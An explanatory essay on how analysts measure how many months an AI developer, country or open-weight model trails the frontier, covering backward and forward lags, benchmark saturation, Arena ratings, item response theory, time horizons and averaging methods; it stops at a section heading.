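# Measuring how far an AI developer is behind the frontier, and whether small groups are catching up

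## What it means to be months behind the frontier

The frontier is made up of the most capable AI models that exist at a given date. Analysts often express how far a developer is behind the frontier as a number of months. Governments and AI companies use these figures to make decisions, but the figures differ a good deal.

Three organisations published estimates of the gaps between AI models in spring 2026. In April, the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford HAI at Stanford University, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. At the start of May, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone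 can download, with closed models, which are available only through their owners' services. It reported at the end of May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

The three organisations could all be right, because they asked different questions. Stanford measured the gap between two countries in points on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch compared open models with closed ones, regardless of country, and measured the gap in months on an index it compiles from many tests. CAISI also measured the gap in months, but for a single model on its own set of tests, some of them unpublished. Fortune (2026) reported that China had nearly closed the gap, which is a fair account of the leaderboard, but converting 2.7% into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores rise.

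### Lag and score gap

The *score gap* is how many points a developer is behind the frontier on some scale at a given date. The *lag* is how far behind it is in time, which can be counted in two ways. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the frontier was at the developer's current level. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the developer will take to reach the frontier's current level.

Take two invented developers, Alder at the frontier and Birch behind it, with their best scores on an invented test:

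| Date | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 110 | 103 |
| January 2026 | 120 | 110 |
| October 2026 | 135 | 120 |

In January 2026 the score gap is 10 points. Alder had Birch's 110 points back in July, so the backward-looking lag is six months. Birch gets to Alder's 120 points in October, so the forward-looking lag is nine. The answers differ because the developers move at different speeds: Alder gained its last 10 points in six months, while Birch takes nine months over its next 10. If both climb in straight lines, each lag is a simple division:

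- backward-looking lag = score gap ÷ the frontier's pace
- forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ the follower's pace

A developer's lag can mean the time since the frontier was at the developer's current level, or the time until the developer reaches today's frontier level. The two are equal only if the developer closes that gap at the same pace as the frontier did. If the developer improves faster, the second lag is shorter than the first.

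The backward-looking lag also doesn't reflect how far the leader has advanced since passing the follower's current score. Suppose Alder had reached 140 points in January instead of 120. Birch's backward-looking lag would still be six months, since Alder passed 110 in July either way. But the score gap would be 30 points, and Birch would need 27 months to close it at its old pace.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) computes the lag as the time between the earliest date on which any closed model had the follower's score or a higher one and the follower's release date. By this measure, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had matched its score of 51 points 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had a score of 60, but the lag would have been 3.4 months even if Fable 5 had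 scored 80.

### Why only the backward-looking lag is known today

A gap opens on the day a frontier model passes some score and closes on the day the follower passes the same score. Until it closes, we know only how long it has lasted so far, so nobody could have filled in the bottom row of the table in January 2026.

Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese with American models includes one gap that had closed and one that was still open. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to surpass it arrived 14 months later, in May 2024. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no Chinese model had surpassed it in Epoch's data, which ran to December. That gap was then eight months old, and nobody could know how long it would last. It closed after about nine months, in January 2026 at the latest, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5. In Epoch AI's later table, Kimi K2.5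 scores 148.2 and o3 scores 147.3, a difference well inside the margin of error.

Gaps that are still open also bias averages. If an analyst dates each gap by when it opened, the average for the past half-year can include only the short gaps, because the longer ones haven't closed yet. That average is therefore too low, and the follower appears to be speeding up even if nothing has changed. Dating each gap by when it closed, which amounts to using the backward-looking lag, avoids the problem.

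A forward-looking lag has to be a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated both the backward-looking and forward-looking lags for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Looking backward, the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese scores until it reached the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched on 7 April. Counting from that launch, the national trend took 11 months to reach the score, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4, while separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai took about 8.6 and 8.8 months. Counting from mid-July, the remaining wait was about five to eight months. The forecast is less certain than these precise figures suggest, because scaling01 had to estimate the scores of both Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview.

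When someone gives a lag without naming the direction, it is usually the backward-looking one, as scaling01 also notes.

### Lagging and leading indicators

Economists call a statistic a *lagging indicator* if it changes only after the thing it measures has changed. Unemployment is one, because employers lay people off some time after business turns down and start hiring again some time after it recovers. Building permits are a *leading indicator*, because builders apply for them before they start construction. "Lagging" in this sense describes the timing of a measure and is unrelated to the follower's lag.

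A model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, lags behind what its developer can do. The developer first has to train the model, which can take months, and then decide when to release it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the launch, as scaling01 points out. Outsiders then have to test the model and publish the results. Stanford collected its leaderboard data in March and published it in April, so anyone who still quotes its 2.7% figure in December 2026 is describing the models of nine months earlier.

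Delays between finishing a model and releasing it cancel out when developers wait equally long. If Alder and Birch both hold finished models for six weeks, the time between their releases equals the time between their finished models. But if Alder holds a model back for three months and Birch releases at once, the release dates make Birch look three months closer than it is. scaling01 suspects that American companies do hold models longer, since they test for safety more thoroughly, and guesses that the true lag could be a month longer than the gap between releases. Epoch AI also warns that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models. It therefore helps to use the term *public frontier* when an estimate covers only models that somebody has released or independently tested.

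Leading indicators measure the inputs to future models, such as chips bought, data centres under construction, money raised and researchers hired. A developer that triples its stock of chips doesn't immediately have a better model, but it may well have one next year. The drawback is that more resources don't always lead to more capable models. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, disputes the popular claim that China's electricity supply is a sign it will win in AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more electricity doesn't help a developer train a bigger model if it lacks advanced chips. Chips are the scarce input in China, so counting them gives a better early warning than counting power stations.

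### Four followers that people confuse

A good deal of the muddle comes from estimates that do not make clear whose lag they measure.

A country's lag is measured by its best model, whichever company built it. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The country's lag can stay short even while each company falls further behind between its own releases, because the best Chinese model can come from DeepSeek, then Alibaba, then Moonshot.

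Open-weight developers share a publishing policy and little else. People treat "open-weight" and "Chinese" as interchangeable because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. This usually does little harm, but the two categories can give different results. On Stanford HAI's leaderboard, the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, scored ten points above the best open-weight model, GLM-5. American frontier companies can also publish open weights. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Epoch AI scores them at 140.8 and 150.0, but that gap of about nine points reflects what OpenAI chose to release openly, not how far one developer was behind another.

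Some companies compete near the top with perhaps a tenth of the frontier's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about one eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower. This compares two training runs, and the ratio between the companies' total computing power may be different. Staff numbers can differ just as much. According to Qian, DeepSeek employed a twentieth as many people as Anthropic at the end of 2025, though companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot are small only in comparison with frontier developers.

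A small group is a team whose money, staff and computing power are all a small fraction of a frontier laboratory's, such as a university lab or a start-up with a few million dollars. None of the three spring estimates measures how far behind such a group is. Treating the open-weight lag as a measure of small groups would have been more understandable in May 2023, when the top open-weight model on the leaderboard was Vicuna-13B, which a group around the University of California, Berkeley made by further training a Meta model. By March 2026 the top open-weight model came from a company, Z.ai. A small group can still download the models such companies publish, so the lag of the models it can run roughly follows the open-weight lag, as far as its hardware allows. But the open-weight lag is poor evidence about what a small group can train from scratch.

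### Who needs the answer

The US government has made lag estimates an official task. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI must also assess the state of international competition. Officials who decide on export controls for chips need to know how far behind a country is. They also need leading indicators, because a chip ban mostly affects models that developers haven't started training. Anthropic bases its argument for protecting the US lead on the country's lead in computing power.

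The most useful measure depends on the decision. Someone who defends computer networks needs to know how long it will be until anyone can download a model with a dangerous skill that only a closed model has today, which means forecasting open-weight developers' lag on that skill. A firm choosing between a cheap open model and an expensive closed one needs the score gap on its own tasks and has little use for a lag in months. A small group deciding whether to train a model or adapt someone else's needs to know what it can achieve with its own budget.

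The size of the lead became a much more important question in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he was proposing to slow his own company too. But he wrote, in a passage quoted by Qian, that pacing is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects would pull ahead if US companies slowed down by more than that. He also hoped that slowing down might provide "even an extra year or two", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, though both of the spring estimates in months put the lead at less than a year.

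That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the argument depends on a different lag. The worry is that a follower country will reach today's American level while the Americans wait, so the relevant lag is the forward-looking one. In the Alder and Birch example, if Alder stops completely in January 2026, Birch draws level in October, so stopping gives nine months of delay, not six. If Alder only halves its pace, Birch gains about 0.28 points a month on it and needs 36 months to draw level. Alder is then at 150 points, which it would have reached in 18 months at full speed. Halving the pace therefore gives 18 months of delay, twice as much as stopping, and Alder has not lost first place.

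All of this assumes that Birch keeps the same pace whatever Alder does. A follower that learns from the leader's models would slow down if the leader did, and one that gets more chips would speed up.

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump rejects slowing down because the United States cannot risk losing its lead. Among people who take the idea seriously, nobody seems to know how large a lead is enough. Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer, but she concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was the larger the better. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead should be in and how long it has to last. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks months are the wrong unit. He argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and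 that the United States therefore has room to slow down. If Parrack is right, the decision should depend more on a leading indicator such as computing power than on any of the lags.

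## Choosing a scale on which models can be compared

The Alder and Birch example assumed that one test could score both developers throughout the period being compared. Real tests rarely stay useful that long, and different tests can give conflicting comparisons of the same two models, so anyone measuring a lag first has to choose a scale.

### A single benchmark

The simplest scale is the share of questions a model gets right on one benchmark. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran Z.ai's open-weight model and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through the same benchmarks. Four of the results, in per cent:

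| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | school maths competition | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in public code | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 scores higher than Mythos Preview on the maths competition, but by fewer than two of the 58 questions. Mythos Preview scores almost twice as high as GLM-5.2 on PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI built. The maths result alone would suggest that Z.ai had caught up.

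The maths test is *saturated*, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. A test that is far too hard doesn't distinguish models either, because they all score close to zero. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* describes a trade-off in how much the difficulty of the questions varies. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures finely but only over a narrow range of ability. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wider range, but its results are noisy because there are few questions at each level.

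Benchmarks now saturate quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found that the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on that benchmark but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Most of those scores came from the developers themselves, so the exact spreads are somewhat uncertain.

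An estimated lag can vanish because the test has too few hard questions to separate the models, then reappear on a harder test even though the models haven't changed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the history of language models into three eras and uses new tests for each.

### Human votes, and where the 2.7% comes from

Arena, the voting leaderboard behind Stanford's 2.7%, can't run out of questions, because voters ask whatever they like. Its scores work like chess ratings. Each model has a strength, and its chance of winning a vote against another model is its strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths. The published score is the logarithm of that strength, rescaled to a convenient size. By the usual chess convention, a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength.

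The Next Web (2026) gives the two scores behind Stanford's figure as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0. Stanford evidently got 2.7% by dividing the 39-point difference by the lower score.

This division is flawed because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any predicted vote, and the American lead would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4%. A percentage of a score makes sense only when zero means none of the quantity being measured, as with money or weight.

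By the chess convention, a 39-point lead gives Opus 4.6 odds of about 1.25 to 1, so it would win roughly 56 votes out of 100 against Dola-Seed, leaving ties aside. Fortune reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 stood above 1,300 points and the best Chinese model below 1,000. A 300-point lead corresponds to about 85 votes in 100, so the gap in votes has shrunk a great deal, and Stanford was right about the direction. The Next Web compares the 2.7% with a 2023 gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on benchmarks, which is a different quantity. Calculated the same way as the 2.7%, the 2023 gap in Arena scores is more than 30%.

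Whether 56 votes in 100 is a small difference depends on what the voters can see. If both answers are correct, voters choose by tone and layout. If the question asks for a hard proof, many voters can't tell which answer is wrong. Arena can therefore separate models by how much people like their answers to ordinary questions, but it is poor at separating them by the hardest thing they can do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more generally that such ratings measure the chance of beating another contestant, and that this chance doesn't translate into an amount of ability.

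### Averages of several benchmarks

A composite average pools several benchmarks so that no single one decides the result. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the best-known example. Averages are easy to understand, but they depend heavily on what goes into them. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks for its May evaluation, and its results yield quite different averages depending on the selection:

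| Benchmarks in the average | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| Five in science and maths | 88.8 | 90.6 |
| Four in coding, cyber security and abstract reasoning | 62.0 | 49.0 |

An index made of the first five would put the Chinese model ahead, while one made of the other four would put it 13 points behind. A compiler could honestly choose either list and defend it.

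Compilers of an index have to keep changing which benchmarks it includes, because models eventually score near the maximum on the old ones. Artificial Analysis numbers the versions of its index, and versions 4.1 and 4.3 are in effect different scales. Two models can swap places between versions although neither model has changed, and the difference between a score on one version and a score on the other is meaningless.

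Cloutier and colleagues tried to even out the difficulty of their benchmarks by setting the best result of each era to 100 and scoring every other model relative to it. In their first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the open-weight Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. At the start of the second era, the gap was 12.1 points. A point differs in size between the two eras because both the tests and the model that defined 100 changed, so these figures don't show that the gap shrank by two thirds. On their newest composite, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the differences between benchmarks and real work.

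### Item response theory

Long before AI, examiners had a similar problem when they needed to compare students who sat different exams. They used *item response theory* (IRT), which gives every student an ability and every question a difficulty, and makes the chance of a right answer depend on the difference between them. Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer searches for the ones that together best reproduce all the recorded results. Applied to AI, the method rates a question as hard if only strong models answer it correctly, and rates a model as strong if it answers hard questions correctly. Because many models have taken some of the same tests, the method can also compare models that have no test in common.

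CAISI uses the simplest version, which has one parameter per question:

- chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same question, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI can therefore describe a gap between two models without specifying a question. It scales θ so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which means 200 points multiply them by the square root of ten, about 3.2.

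CAISI's May evaluation put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points, Opus 4.6 at 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.4 mini at 749. To turn the lead of GPT-5.5 over DeepSeek into odds:

1. Subtract the scores: 1,260 − 800 = 460 points.
2. Divide by 400 and raise ten to that power: 10^1.15 is about 14.
3. Pick a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1.
4. Multiply: GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%.

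The same calculation for easier and harder tasks gives these expected success rates:

| Model | Points | Hard task | Medium task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 61% | 93% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 26% | 76% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 8% | 43% | 87% |

The 460-point lead corresponds to a gap of 51 percentage points on the hard task and nine on the easy one. The two lowest models are too close to rank with confidence. CAISI's 95% margins are 28 points for DeepSeek and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so their ranges overlap.

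The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, and adds a slope for each benchmark. In the current version, as Epoch AI sets it out:

- expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A steep benchmark separates models sharply when their capability is near its difficulty, and hardly at all elsewhere. Epoch compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The effect of an ECI gain on the odds therefore depends on the benchmark. Ten points multiply the odds by about two on WeirdML and about eight on ARC-AGI.

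Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no margin of error by definition. Every other model has a 90% interval for its position relative to these two. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any steady rise in scores over time isn't built into the formula.

These comparisons assume that one number can describe a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, that this is false, but they adopt the assumption for simplicity. When they examined where the predictions failed, they found that several Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A developer that specialises can therefore be closer to the frontier in its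 own field than its ECI suggests. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, but this gives each developer four lags, and someone must decide which one matters.

IRT also assumes that, once ability is accounted for, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail for AI benchmarks. If a benchmark contains twenty variants of one problem, a model that knows the trick gets credit twenty times. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) cautions that examiners calibrate questions on large, stable populations of students, while AI models are few and always changing, so estimates of question difficulty may keep shifting.

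A statistical composite is usually the best starting point for measuring a lag. It covers a longer period than any single benchmark, weighs hard tests differently from easy ones, and comes with a margin of error.

### The length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task in a collection, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. At an 80% threshold, the horizon is about a fifth as long.

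The unit is easy to grasp, and the measure can reveal differences that a percentage hides. If a task consists of many steps that must all succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing 69 in a row. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138, so a gain of half a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from noise on most benchmarks, doubles the horizon.

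The scale has no upper limit, but horizons can be measured only up to the length of the longest tasks in the collection. Once a model completes even those, its horizon is a guess until somebody adds longer ones, and measuring how long those take people is expensive. Many followers have no measured horizon. Horizons can instead be estimated from the capability scores of Ho and colleagues, which predict the logarithm of the horizon fairly well, accounting for 85% of the variation. According to Epoch AI, five points on the ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon when the index launched. An estimate made this way is subject to the errors of both scales.

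### Why the gap closes on some scales and grows on others

A percentage can't go above 100, while a time horizon can grow without limit. This difference determines the result of a long-run comparison, sometimes before anyone has collected data. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that models trained on a fixed budget, which they call meek, will eventually perform about as well as models whose budgets grow exponentially. They noted that convergence on a benchmark might reflect only the limits of the test. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, works out the conditions under which their conclusion holds.

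Their setting has two developers. One raises its spending on training every year and the other never does. Both benefit from better chips and better algorithms, so the *effective compute* of each, meaning its computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows exponentially, but at different rates. The question is what happens to the difference in score as time goes on. The answer depends on how the score rises with effective compute, C:

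| Measure | How it depends on C | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (error in predicting unseen text) | A × C^−α + E | shrinks to zero |
| Accuracy on a benchmark | e^(−T × A × C^−α) | shrinks to zero |
| A measure that grows as log log C | log log C | settles at a constant |
| Number of nines of reliability | α × log C, less a constant | grows by the same amount each year |
| Time horizon, Arena-style strength | C^k | grows exponentially |

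In the formulas, A, α and k are positive constants, E is the error that no model can remove, and T is the number of words or word pieces in an answer. One "nine" of reliability means 90%, two mean 99%, and three mean 99.9%.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap on any measure with an upper limit must vanish, for a simple reason: both developers approach the same ceiling, and the leader can't go through it. If a measure has no ceiling, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, which is extraordinarily slow. (The proof requires the measure to behave smoothly.)

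They illustrate this with METR's data. They assume that chips improve by a factor of 1.36 a year, algorithms by 2.8 and frontier spending by 3.0. The fixed-budget developer's effective compute then grows 3.8-fold a year and the frontier's 11.4-fold, so the former moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed. Both start from GPT-4 in March 2023, and the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months. Their formulas give:

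| Years after GPT-4 | 50% horizon: frontier | 50% horizon: fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks: frontier | Success on one-hour tasks: fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

For the same two developers, the gap on one-hour tasks first widens from 22 to 26 points and then shrinks to under three, while the gap in horizon grows from less than an hour to about 14,000 hours. Fogelson and colleagues call the figures stylised and don't offer them as forecasts. They also assume that every developer gets the new algorithms, so the fixed-budget developer would do worse if frontier companies kept their algorithms secret.

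The backward-looking lag is the same whichever pair of columns one uses. After ten years the fixed-budget developer is where the frontier was after five and a half, so it lags by four and a half years, and the lag is still growing. Stretching or squeezing a scale changes the score gap but not the date on which the frontier passed a given level. This is a good reason to prefer lags to score gaps over long periods, as long as the test can still distinguish the two levels. An ordinary benchmark often can't do this when both developers score above 97%.

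A lag of four and a half years may still not matter to a particular user. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess. Engines can keep getting stronger, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a better engine. Some dangerous skills may be similar. If a model can do harm once it is able to guide a novice through a procedure, it makes little difference how far the frontier has advanced since. But in a contest between attackers and defenders, the lead itself may matter.

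### Revisions and missing scores

Statistical composites also change after publication. Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can slightly change other models' scores. If the follower's score comes from one edition and the frontier's from another, some of the gap between them may be due to the revision.

CAISI's two assessments show how hard it is to separate such effects. In May, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, released in August 2025. In July, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Measured by the release dates of those American models, GLM-5.2 is four months ahead of DeepSeek. Yet the two have nearly identical scores on the seven software, science and maths benchmarks in CAISI's July table. On PortBench, for example, DeepSeek scored 43.8% and GLM-5.2 41.7%, well within the margin of error. GLM-5.2 did better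 on one cyber benchmark, with 39% against an estimated 32%. CAISI also changed its tests between the two assessments. Abstract reasoning, which made up a fifth of the weight in May and on which DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 46% to 79%, does not appear in the July table. The cyber result may account for part of the four-month gap and the change of tests for another part, but the published tables don't show how much each contributed.

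Missing scores can also make a simple average misleading. For the original version of the ECI, Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, about a fifth. In CAISI's May data, GPT-5.4 mini has no score for ARC-AGI-2, a hard abstract reasoning test, because of technical problems. Its average over the other eight tests is 72.8, slightly above DeepSeek's 72.1 over all nine, because it leaves out the hard test. On the eight tests that both models took, DeepSeek averages 75.4.

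IRT avoids this error because it accounts for the missing test's difficulty, but it can't supply the missing information. When Kimi K3 came out, the British AI Security Institute and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's overall cyber score therefore rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

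Missing scores affect small groups most. Epoch gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also tests frontier models first, so its coverage of smaller models is spottier, according to a reply under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A university lab that wants to know how far behind it is will often have to run the benchmarks itself.

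### The harness and the host

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its *harness*, which consists of the prompts, the software that lets the model use tools, and the limit on how many tokens (word-pieces) it can use. CAISI ran its maths tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a degree of confidence. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. The five models in CAISI's table are less than four points apart on each of these tests, so changing the prompt could affect a score more than changing the model.

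The harness can affect scores more on longer tasks. CAISI gets lower scores than other testers on SWE-bench Verified, and suspects that its prompts, tools and token limits are the reason. Stanford reported nearly 100% on that benchmark in April, while the best model in CAISI's July table got 90%. If an analyst takes the follower's score from one tester and the leader's from the other, the measured lag will include the difference between the testers. CAISI gives all models the same basic agent software and token budgets, which makes its comparisons fair in one sense. But customers use Claude inside Anthropic's own tools, and Cloutier and colleagues think that the model and harness together are now what counts. A common harness is better for measuring how far one model is behind another, while each developer's own harness is better for measuring how far behind its product is.

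Anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, and its score can depend on how they do it. To save memory, a host may *quantise* the model, which means storing its parameters with fewer bits, or limit how much text it can take in. Either can lower the model's score and make the follower seem further behind than it is. CAISI ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers instead of using outside hosts. For GLM-5.2 it chose an 8-bit version, since Z.ai itself seems to serve that one, and checked the set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. It warns that tests through other hosts may give different results, but it didn't measure how different. Until somebody does, a low score from an unknown host is weak evidence that an open-weight model is far behind.

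## Turning scores into months

To turn a score gap into months, an analyst needs to know when the frontier reached each score. There are three common ways to use those dates. Even when all the scores come from one table, these methods give lags ranging from roughly five to six and a half months for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026.

### The threshold clock

The simplest procedure times how long each gap stayed open. It works on a single benchmark:

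1. Mark levels on the benchmark, for example every five percentage points.
2. For each level, find the first closed model that reached it. The clock starts on that model's release date.
3. Find the first open-weight model that reached the same level. The clock stops on its release date, and the time in between is one measured gap.
4. Drop the gap if some important model that nobody tested would probably have got there first. If the same two models crossed several levels together, count them once.
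5. File each gap under the open model's release date, then average the gaps from several benchmarks.

For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. If o1-preview was the first closed model to pass a given level and R1 was the first open model to pass it, the measured lag at that level is 130 days.

Step 4 takes judgement because few benchmarks have results for every major model. The measured lag will be too long if testers skipped the open model that would have reached the score first, and too short if they skipped the closed one.

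We can also measure lag on a composite index, each time an open model sets a new record for open models. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 had set such a record by June 2026. Their lags at release ran from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI, using its own tests, estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, keeps a similar record in days. He uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time, unlike the better-known Intelligence Index. He measures the lag as yaroslavvb does, counting back from the day a model's weights became public:

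| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3's 95-day lag is about three months. scaling01 had put the same model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, based on an estimated ECI score, and thezvi guessed six months in *On Kimi K3*, with a minimum of four. Much of the difference comes from the scale and the tests used, so a lag in months means little unless the analyst names the scale.

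### The day-by-day comparison

Epoch AI's procedure measures the lag on every day of a period, whether or not anyone released a model that day. Epoch AI used it on its capabilities index, the ECI, for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest score among those released so far.
2. List the closed models that held the record on earlier dates.
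3. Make many *bootstrap samples*. Each one draws benchmark results at random from the full set, with some results repeated and others left out, and recalculates every model's ECI from that draw.
4. In each sample, compare the open model with each past record-holder. If the open model wins in at least 5% of the samples, treat it as having plausibly caught up with that record-holder.
5. Find the most recent date on which the frontier was still a model that the open one has caught up with, and count the days since then.
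6. Average the result over all the days in the period.

The comparison in step 4 is *paired*, meaning that it always sets two scores from the same sample against each other.

The average lag was four months. It rises to six if the open model's best-estimate score must be higher than the closed model's. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

Epoch AI made an earlier estimate in October 2025, covering January 2023 to October 2025. Its headline figure was three months, or 3.5 before rounding, with a score gap of 7 points. Open models may have fallen further behind in 2026, but the two estimates don't establish this. The 90% interval around the 3.5 months ran from 1.1 to 5.3, which includes the later figure, and Epoch also changed how it averaged. In October it drew one rising line for open models and one for closed models, then averaged the horizontal distance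 between them over all scores. In May it averaged over days instead.

Averaging over scores instead of days can change the average lag a lot. Suppose the frontier gains 2 points in a slow year, when the lag is 12 months, and 16 points in a fast year, when the lag is 3 months. The average over days is 7.5 months, because both years count equally. The average over points is 4 months, because the slow year accounts for only 2 of the 18 points.

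This probably helps explain why Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months between China and the United States, about twice the open-closed figure for much the same years. Epoch averaged the China-US comparison over days. It also used a stricter rule, counting two models as level only if their scores were within one ECI point. The followers also differed, so Meta's Llama models shorten the open-weight lag but not China's.

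### Dividing by the slope

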